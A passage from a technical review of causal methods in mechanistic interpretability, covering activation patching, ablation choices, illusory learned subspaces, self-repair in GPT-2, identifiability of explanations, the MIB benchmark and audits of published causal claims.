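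Observation was a better guide to which features mattered within a run. With Qwen3-8B on easy science questions, removing the features shared by both runs lowered the answer's probability by 0.94, and removing an equal number of the most strongly active features lowered it by the same amount. Removing features active in only one of the two runs lowered it by 0.14 to 0.18. Researchers can find the most active features without an intervention, so here too observation was a good way to pick candidates.

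*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) examines an explanation based on correlational evidence. Latent reasoning models feed vectors back into themselves instead of writing their intermediate steps in words. Earlier researchers had decoded these vectors in one such model, Coconut, on a task that required finding a route through a graph. The vectors seemed to hold several candidate routes at first and then narrow to the correct one, and the researchers interpreted this as a breadth-first search.

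Aswal's team trained Coconut from GPT-2 small, along with a control that had the same training schedule but replaced the fed-back vectors with fixed, learned ones. The control showed the same narrowing pattern, so the feedback was not what produced it. The team then removed the intermediate vectors altogether:

| Model | Graph task, accuracy | With vectors removed | Arithmetic, accuracy | With vectors removed |
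|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with its training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut hardly depended on the vectors on the graph task, where the search pattern was clearest, but depended on them heavily on arithmetic. Removal alone could be misleading if the model had a backup route, but a patching test supported the same conclusion. Inserting the original vectors into a run on a different prompt recovered none of the original output on the graph task and much of it on arithmetic.

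The control served as a null model and had already refuted part of the search explanation without any intervention on Coconut's activations. But only the interventions could show that the vectors mattered for one task and not the other.

### A benchmark for finding circuits and variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. It used four tasks: the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The benchmark has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a network stores a particular variable.

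The circuit track scores a method at many circuit sizes, so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the network's connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly circuits favour the right answer, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits depart from the full network in either direction, and 0 is best. A circuit can therefore score well on CPR and badly on CMD. On Gemma-2-2B, one method's circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the network did, giving a CPR of 3.2. Such circuits contain helpful components but don't describe the network well.

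Mueller's team also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly whether each method ranked the right connections above the wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC for this test and the CMD for two ordinary models on the task with Mary and John.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
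| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Estimate averaged over several inputs between the two prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Estimate averaged over several activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (not causal) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The estimate averaged over inputs did best overall. Information flow routes, which keeps a connection if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, did far worse on ordinary models, and its CMD was worse than that of random circuits on three of the eleven combinations of model and task. But it matched the averaged estimate on the model with a known circuit. CMD is itself based on intervening on everything outside the circuit, so it favours methods that predict the effects of such interventions. Causal methods have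 a much smaller advantage on the known circuit, which is the more neutral test.

Still, results from one model are weak evidence. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, which gives some idea of the noise. Exact patching did even worse, although it measures each connection's effect directly. Mueller's team had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it can miss joint effects because it tests connections one at a time.

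For the variable track, the team compared features by interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search was the best method on average, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons, and often worse. When the variable was the position of the correct choice in Gemma-2-2B's science questions, average accuracy across layers was 76% for distributed alignment search, 63% for neurons and 54% for autoencoder features. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it learns new directions to maximise the same score that the benchmark uses, whereas the autoencoders were trained without reference to the task. Neurons have no such advantage, so the autoencoder features' failure to beat them is harder to attribute to an unfair comparison.

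All the methods did poorly at finding the "carry the one" variable in addition, with average accuracy of 31% to 33% in Gemma and at most 54% in Llama. We can't tell from the score whether the methods missed the variable or the models add in some other way.

The benchmark has a public leaderboard, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries from a competition that autumn. One team averaged the rankings from four circuit-finding methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, compared with 1.85 for the best gradient estimate and 2.30 for exact patching. This is progress in finding helpful components more than in describing what the network does.

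Another team kept only connections whose effect had the same sign across resampled training data. This produced some of the best CMD scores, but the gains were small because several earlier scores were already within 0.05 of zero. On Llama's colour questions, its CMD was 0.45, worse than an older method's 0.09. On the variable track, nonlinear maps improved results substantially. All of these entries refine causal methods, so the leaderboard provides little new evidence on whether correlational methods could compete.

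### Finding a fact and changing it

If causal measures find the right components, editing those components should be a good way to change what a network does, but an early test did not support this. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues located factual knowledge in GPT models by adding noise to the representation of a name, such as "Space Needle", then restoring one activation at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The middle MLP layers had the largest effects, and the team changed facts by editing the weights there. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues checked whether edits worked better at the layers where this tracing found a stronger effect for the fact in question. They found almost no relationship, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing results did.

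The tracing may still be right. When a fact passes through a chain of layers, an edit to any of them can change the output, even if that layer only passes the fact along. Tracing looks for the place where restoring an activation brings an answer back, which is a different estimand from the place where new weights can best override that answer. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found in 2025 that well-optimised edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

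Localisation can still help with editing if it targets the right step. In 2024 Phillip Guo and colleagues edited the components that look up a fact, instead of those found by tracing from the output. Their edits held up better when they asked for the fact in a different format, and when they tried to retrain the model on the old answer.

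## Do interventions show how the network normally works?

A successful edit can override a mechanism without revealing it, and so can an intervention made only to measure something. Either one puts the network in a state it may never reach by itself. The network's response may then depend on the replacement value, on a route it doesn't normally use, or on other components changing what they do.

### What to put in a component's place

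Suppose a component outputs 6 for a singular subject and 4 for a plural one, each half the time. Later layers subtract 5 and produce a singular verb if the result is positive and a plural verb if it is negative. Setting the component to zero makes the result −5, which is five times as strong a signal for the plural as any real sentence gives. Setting it to its mean, 5, makes the result 0, which favors neither form. Replacing its value with one from a random sentence produces the wrong verb form half the time.

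All three replacements delete the information about the subject, but zero and the random value also add something false. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the added damage "spoofing". To minimise it, they replace the activation with the constant a* that keeps the network's outputs closest to normal:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(N(x) with do(A = a), N(x))

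N(x) is the network's output on input x, A is the component's activation, and L measures the difference between the two outputs. In the example a* is 5, but for a real component Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the current input does less damage on average than a*, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws.

The comparison of methods covered the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. In the table, counterfactual ablation means replacing a component's activation with its activation on a matched prompt that uses unrelated names.

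| Ablation | What it asks | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component output nothing? | 11% | 0.59 |
| Random input | What if it responded to another sentence? | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean | What if it gave its average output? | 33% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | What if it responded to a matched sentence without the relevant names? | 89% | 1 |
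| Optimal | How well could the network do with a fixed value here? | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation is spoofing, meaning harm done by the odd value that replaces the component's output. But optimal ablation misses components that give the same output on every input. The optimal constant for such a component is that output, so its score is zero even if the network would fail without it. Zero ablation would reveal it.

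The choice of ablation method affects circuits as well as single components. Joseph Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that it changes a circuit's faithfulness score. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the direction of patching and the choice of prompts also matter. They ranked GPT-2 small's heads once by noising and once by denoising. The two rankings correlated at 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but at 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

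The simplest precaution is to repeat the experiment with a second kind of replacement. If a component ranks high under both, the finding is more reliable. Where matched prompts exist, counterfactual ablation is a good default because it leaves most of the context intact.

### Activations the network never produces

Even when every replacement value comes from a real run, the patched activation may be one that no input produces. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first run with the second neuron's value from the second run gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that some such swaps produce activations outside the natural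 region unless that region is a box aligned with the neurons. The paper also reports unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the layer's output doesn't change. But v can still change what individual weights contribute to that output, so whether the departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested.

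In the harmful cases, the network gives the expected answer through a mechanism that ordinary inputs don't trigger. In one of the paper's examples, a network answers "class A" if any of three units is active. Ordinary class-A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and no ordinary input activates the third. The analyst takes two class-B activations and adds to each the average difference between the classes, which changes both answers to A. In one case the first unit becomes active, as it does on some class-A inputs, but in the other only the third does. The second case is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A, but the analyst could not learn this from the output alone.

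An abnormal activation may also leave the answer unchanged on the tested prompts but make the network respond, in other contexts, to a signal that would normally be too weak to matter. Testing the same intervention in several contexts reduces the risk of missing this effect, but nobody can test every context.

The paper proposes changing how distributed alignment search learns its directions. If a patched activation should represent "amount above the lower bound, below the upper bound", the analyst averages natural activations from inputs with those properties and adds a penalty for the patched activation's distance from this average. A small penalty made patched activations more natural without lowering interchange intervention accuracy in the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model that judged whether a price fell inside a range. In a synthetic task, a version of the penalty also helped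 the learned directions transfer to classes outside their training data. However, the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures from natural activations, and according to the paper, a small departure can still activate a hidden route.

### A direction that creates its own effect

Learned directions can mislead in a way that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe with a three-neuron network. The network copies its input x to its output y:

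h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries information from the input to the output. The analyst runs the network on x = 1 and patches in activations from x = 5.

| What the analyst patches | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
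| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row shows the illusion. Patching along the diagonal gives h₁ + h₂ its value from the other run and leaves h₁ − h₂ and h₃ unchanged. Because h₁ − h₂ is fixed, raising the sum from 1 to 5 raises both neurons by 2. The sum differed between the runs only because of the disconnected neuron, but the patch puts half of that difference in the dormant one. The output then matches that of a correct patch, although the neuron that normally carries the signal still holds 1.

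A transformer's MLP layers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. Makelov et al. used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode which name came first in the task with Mary and John. Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%.

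Removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching again reduced the effect to 13.5%, so most of the effect had depended on a part of the activation that the model doesn't use. The same check on a direction in the residual stream reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and other experiments confirmed that the model uses this direction.

### Illusion or hidden structure?

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful, and disputed how common the problem is. They argued that well-supported cases could be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion" (quoted in Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026, *Whose Effect Is It?*).

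The dispute is partly about which units of a network are real. Makelov's team acknowledges that the labels in the three-neuron example are arbitrary. Rotating the axes could make the diagonal the working route and the other two axes the disconnected and dormant ones. In GPT-2, however, the rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the architecture. The MLP might also carry two real signals that normally cancel, which the patch separates. Makelov's team finds this implausible because, by their argument, nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

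Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a control that doesn't require settling this question. The analyst also patches the whole state at the same place in the network, a step that involves no learning. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the opposite way. For example, if the state changes by (1, 0) and the output responds equally to both coordinates, the whole change has an effect of 1. The largest effect of any single direction is 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21.

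In tests of six small models at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, replacing the direction learned by distributed alignment search had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole state at 16,489 combinations. At 4,300, the learned direction had a significant positive effect but the whole state did not. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

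The usual training goal rewards making the other answer as likely as possible, which favors directions that exaggerate the effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared. This result is nearly inevitable, but it confirms that the size of a learned effect depends partly on the training goal.

The control can miss an illusory effect that is no larger than the real one. In the three-neuron network, patching the whole hidden layer also gives 5, so the diagonal would pass the control. The diagonal would fail the other check, because removing its disconnected part leaves only h₂, and patching h₂ has no effect. Analysts should therefore run both checks on a learned direction.

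### How often is the mechanism wrong?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted abnormal routes in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters to find out which tests detect them. The routes were inactive on every benchmark prompt. Liu and Chen then switched them off to see which successful interventions depended on them.

Distributed alignment search readily found the planted pathways. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of its successes ran mostly through planted pathways of the three more visible kinds. In GPT-2 small, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carry the real signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes on the task still ran through the planted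 pathways, even with the penalty.

Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not help distinguish successes through a planted pathway from genuine ones. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Successes through the planted pathway tended to look more natural, perhaps because the pathway let a small change in the activation alter the decision.

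In their own test, Liu and Chen rerun the intervention while forcing each later MLP neuron to stay within the range it takes on natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. For pathways that produced only an unusual combination of ordinary values, it was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions of the test did better in some models, but none was reliable.

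In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This supports the view that gross illusions are uncommon, at least on these simple tasks. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the successes on subject-verb agreement relied on such neurons when the search could not use the main directions. However, the same threshold detected at most 2.6% of the successes through planted in-range pathways, so nobody knows how common subtler illusions are.

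### Components that make up for a loss

Removing a component can change what other components do. Later layers can compensate for the missing component, which can make an important component look unimportant. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the "hydra effect", and other researchers call it self-repair.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured such changes in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. The table shows how much patching one head reduces the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A negative number means that the head normally makes this difference smaller.

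| Head | Effect in the intact network | Effect after ablating the main name movers |
|---|---|---|
| A backup name mover | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Another backup name mover | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| A head that opposes the right name | −1.25 | 0.27 |

The largest change came from a head that stopped suppressing the correct name, so compensation can come from less suppression as well as from backup heads taking over. Three other heads that Wang's team had classed as backups had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working.

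Compensation also occurs in whole groups of heads. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was gone, because they were then pushing the output towards the wrong name.

The team's main diagnostic is the difference between noising and denoising:

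interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

Both effects are positive if the head helps. For one name mover, denoising gave 2.58 and noising gave 0.29, so the interaction, calculated before rounding, was −2.28. In the noising run, the rest of the network still had the clean prompt and could largely compensate for the loss. Heads that detect repeated names showed the reverse pattern, with almost no effect under denoising and a clear one under noising, because they only matter when later heads can use their output. A large positive or negative interaction suggests that the head's score depends on the state of the rest of the network.

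The interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly, and small if the two prompts produce similar activations. Closely matched prompts are therefore a partial remedy, but they can make the ranking miss parts of the circuit. When the team swapped only the two names, all four of the circuit's induction heads dropped out of the top 26, including one that had ranked second with unrelated names. Compiled transformers avoid the problem almost entirely. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, no component had any measurable interaction, so benchmarks built from them are a poor test of how well a method handles compensation.

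An analyst can check for compensation more directly by ablating a head and its suspected backups together, or by holding later components at their original values to measure what the head contributes before they compensate. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Holding components fixed mixes activations from different runs and may push the network outside its normal range. Neither check is needed if the question is only whether the network can work without the head, because ablating the head alone already measures the result after compensation.

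### Chains that don't carry an effect

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces some of these problems to Lewis's definition of a cause. For example, tests of single components miss redundant causes, as in the OR network.

Mueller's other point is that counterfactual dependence does not always carry along a chain. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no:

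duck = boulder, survive = 1 + duck − boulder

With the boulder rolling, setting duck to 0 changes survive from 1 to 0. Setting boulder to 0 also changes duck to 0, but survive stays at 1 because the effects of the two changes cancel.

The arrows in a circuit diagram can mislead in the same way. A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. A's effect would be guaranteed to reach the output if A could put B into every possible state and every path from A to the output went through B. Mueller thinks neither condition will hold for most neurons or attention heads, since each receives many inputs and information can usually go around it. To claim an effect along the whole chain, the analyst has to change A and measure the output.

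But keeping only components that change the output can leave out earlier components that influence the ones kept. Marks and colleagues had found a feature in Pythia-70M that helps to continue numbered lists, but their circuit included no earlier features leading to it. Mueller repeated the search, targeting that feature's activation instead of the next token, and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. The search also found features for citations, which may reflect only the text that Mueller used. Mueller suggests including some of these upstream features when the aim is to predict how a model will generalise, and leaving them out when the aim is only to edit or prune it.

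## Does the evidence single out one explanation, and does it need to?

Two analysts who make different choices about upstream features will draw different circuits for the same behaviour, and both circuits may pass every test. A quantity is identifiable if only one value is compatible with the available evidence. Explanations that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class, and more evidence of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

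The coin network shows how better evidence shrinks such a class. Suppose the analyst knows that units A and B both copy the coin and that the output depends only on A and B, but doesn't know how. In every recorded run, the two units and the output are all 0 or all 1. Four rules fit those records:

| The output is | Coin is 1, no intervention | Coin is 1, B set to 0 | Coin is 1, A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
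| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Recordings alone can't distinguish the four rules. Setting B to 0 while the coin is 1 splits them into two pairs, and setting A to 0 in another run leaves only one rule. But some questions can be answered without identifying the rule. Setting both units to 1 gives an output of 1 under all four rules, so the recordings are enough to determine the effect of that intervention.

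The analyst of a trained network already knows how its components are connected, but must decide which simplified explanation of the network to accept, using scores such as faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). An explanation is identifiable here if it is the only one that scores well enough to be accepted.

### Trying every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the exclusive-or of two bits. They used both of the usual methods for finding an explanation.

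One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The team ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate whose value matched the neuron's activations. They found 535.8 such interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

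The other route is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The team tried two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Not both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
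| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "at least one, not both" and "only one" algorithms are different computations. The first has the same internal values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the second has the same internal values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Yet the team found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, including some for each algorithm.

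As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit route and from 8 to 3,700 by the algorithm route, excluding networks where the search found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. These counts are too low because the team skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

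In another way, the counts exaggerate the problem. A circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two explanations. Exclusive-or also has only four possible inputs, so there are few inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Language models perform far more than four tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations for them too.

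However, using a larger network and realistic data does not by itself remove the problem. The team trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a perfect circuit for the full network.

Preferring the smallest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments. The team suggests stricter criteria, such as requiring evidence that the variables an explanation omits have no effect. Méloux and others later built this test into the Causal Abstraction Error. The test should eliminate circuits that omit a working backup path, but it can't distinguish between two algorithms that both account for every part.

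### A map that fits any algorithm

Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of allowed redescriptions of the network, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any redescription is allowed, the definition excludes almost nothing. Under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, as measured by swaps between real inputs.

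| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| One could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ends | True of text and digital images |
| At every layer, different inputs produce different activations | True with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding, and roughly true in practice |
| At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models |
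| The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables | Likely for large networks |
| The network solves the task | Usually true of a network that someone wants to explain |

In the proof, the alignment map effectively works as a lookup table. Suppose the adding network computes b + c first, but the hypothesis is that it computes a + b first. If every input produces a different activation, the map can label the activation for (1, 2, 3) as "a + b = 3, c = 3" and the one for (4, 5, 6) as "a + b = 9, c = 6". Swapping the second input's a + b into the first then requires an activation labelled "a + b = 9, c = 3", and the map can assign that label to one that makes the network answer 12. With enough such labels, every swap gives the predicted answer, even though the network never computes a + b.

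A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find one, so the team also trained some. They replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a flexible, invertible nonlinear function and applied it to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was the one with Mary and John, and the algorithm's single variable recorded the order of the names.

IIA was 100% in models with random weights. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though less well after training than before. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In a separate experiment, where the task was to compare two pairs of objects, a small network with random weights reached an IIA above 80%.

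A network with random weights has no procedure for working out who received the gift. It supplies distinct activations and a way of turning them into outputs, and the map learns the rest. This is like a powerful probe memorising random labels, except that the measure here is interventional.

The search did not always succeed. The score for an algorithm that only remembers the first object stayed at about 50%, even with the nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, since the activations do seem to contain the object's identity. A poor score from a flexible map can therefore mean that the search failed rather than that the network lacks the variable.

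### Linear maps, simple maps and unfamiliar names

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues point to successes with linear maps in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other areas, and say that nobody has found a nonlinearly stored causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Later layers can also easily read information stored linearly, which is a practical reason to expect linear storage.

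Most of those studies looked only for linear structure, which makes the record less impressive than it sounds. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found nonlinear storage in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence. The networks stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. A search limited to rotations could miss a variable stored this way.

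Another reply is to allow nonlinear maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers who train probes have tried this with control tasks and description length, but have never agreed on how much complexity a given accuracy justifies. The training history of Pythia-410M suggests one use for the idea. An eight-layer map achieved near-perfect IIA from the start, when the model's weights were random. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy, which began to improve after about 3,000 steps. The simplest map that works therefore gives some information about training, even when the best possible score does not.

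Sutter and his co-authors find the linear result suggestive but admit they can't formally justify that intuition. The linear map's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's task accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the answer.

Testing on new inputs is more promising. The nonlinear maps passed a test on held-out sentences that contained names from the training set, but did badly when all the names were new, as one would expect of a lookup table. This fits Geiger and colleagues' view that a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. However, whether the maps passed depended entirely on what the analysts counted as new.

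If an algorithm aligns with a trained network through a simple map, still aligns on unfamiliar inputs, and doesn't align with random networks, the alignment is unlikely to come from a lookup table. But a linear search may fail because the network lacks the variable or because it stores the variable nonlinearly, and if only a flexible map succeeds, either the network uses the variable or the map supplied it. A successful result also doesn't rule out other algorithms, since two can pass the same checks, as the one-bound and two-bound accounts of Alpaca did.

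### Saying what remains undetermined

Joshi and colleagues accept that evidence will often leave several explanations. They ask researchers to state the estimand, the interventions behind the claim, and the equivalence class, meaning the explanations that those interventions can't tell apart. For the circuit in the Mary and John task, researchers might report that replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over unrelated names preserves a certain share of the logit difference. They would add that other circuits might preserve as much, rather than claim to have found "the" circuit.

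Which explanations an analyst can tell apart depends on what they can do to the system. Joshi and her co-authors compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but holding a magnet near them does. Similarly, an analyst who only sees texts where sentiment and topic change together can't find out whether a network represents them separately.

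They also suggest that different uses can tolerate different amounts of ambiguity:

| Use | What can stay undetermined |
|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two groups | Any invertible linear mixing of the features, since a linear classifier can undo it |
| Steering by a concept | Mixing among the features that make up the concept, but not with other features |
| Editing one piece of knowledge | Only the order and scale of the features |

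This is a proposal, and which classes are enough in practice is still an open question. The proposal is more useful than always demanding a unique explanation, because it ties the standard of evidence to what someone wants to do.

Causal representation learning may offer methods for narrowing the class of explanations. Researchers in this field assume that meaningful variables c, such as sentiment and topic, produce the observations x through an unknown function, x = g(c). They look for conditions under which the data determine c, except for the order and scale of the variables.

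Without such conditions, the task is impossible. A model that stores sentiment as 2 and topic as 1 could instead store their sum, 3, and their difference, 1, and reconstruct the text just as well. Sparse autoencoders narrow the options by training features to be seldom active, but different sparse dictionaries can still score about equally well.

Joshi's earlier method, the sparse shift autoencoder, uses pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown ways. Suppose an activation is s·u + t·v, where s is sentiment, t is topic, and u and v are directions. The activations of two texts differ by a multiple of u if only the sentiment changes, and by a multiple of v if only the topic changes. With enough variety in the changes, the method provably recovers both directions. If sentiment and topic always change together by equal amounts, every difference is a multiple of u + v, and the method can recover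 only that combination.

A guarantee like this is useful because it specifies the condition to check. But it concerns only what the activations contain. Joshi and her co-authors note that recovering a feature uniquely doesn't show that the network uses it. An analyst could identify unit B perfectly even if B had no effect on anything. It is also unclear how often natural text varies enough to meet the condition.

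### Two audits of published claims

The pilot study of 50 papers compared the causal level of each claim's wording with the level its method could support. Of 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%) were worded above that level, 76 by one level and 23 by two. A typical one-level gap was calling the result of activation patching "the circuit" for a behaviour. The share of such overstated claims averaged 64% in papers on finding circuits and 35% in applied papers, and was the same in abstracts as elsewhere.

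The 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 63%, but it accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of papers. The coding is a larger source of doubt, because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did most of it under human supervision. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the classification with a fixed prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the claim. The latter was below the threshold of 0.6 that the team had set in advance. The share of claims classified as having a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models, and was 42% for Opus 4.5.

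Even the paper's own guidance is inconsistent. The coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. A probing study that says a model "encodes" sentiment therefore has no gap between claim and evidence under the checklist, but the largest possible gap under the coding rules. The audit is good evidence for the team's conclusion that the field's verbs are ambiguous, but poor evidence of how often researchers claim too much.

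Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for stated assumptions instead of strong verbs in ten well-known papers, all coded by one person. None had a section on the assumptions its causal claims required, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three did so in part.

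Two people then coded 30 papers and again recorded no such section. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found one in the main text. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers used a score in place of an argument, depending on how one settles their disagreements. Agreement beyond chance was 0.43 on that question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

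Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions in a numbered section, test or stress at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed. They borrow the practice from econometrics, where it gave critics something specific to challenge, though it didn't end disputes. Their slogan, "validation is not identification", fits the exclusive-or network, where 159 alignments had perfect scores.

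Their main example is less convincing. They fault Wang's team for not stating the assumption that the circuit for Mary and John contains every route to the answer. But the team tested the circuit for completeness and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test, so readers could already learn that the assumption was doubtful. A separate section would have made this easier to find.

### Counterfactuals about activations and about concepts

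Part of the gap in the larger audit depends on when an experiment can support a counterfactual claim. Joshi and colleagues use the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris". Would it have said "Rome" if the activation at layer 5 had been the one from a prompt about the Colosseum? Pearl's method for such questions has three steps:

1. Use the observed run to infer any hidden factors that affected it.
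2. Set the activation to its new value.
3. Rerun the model with the hidden factors held fixed.

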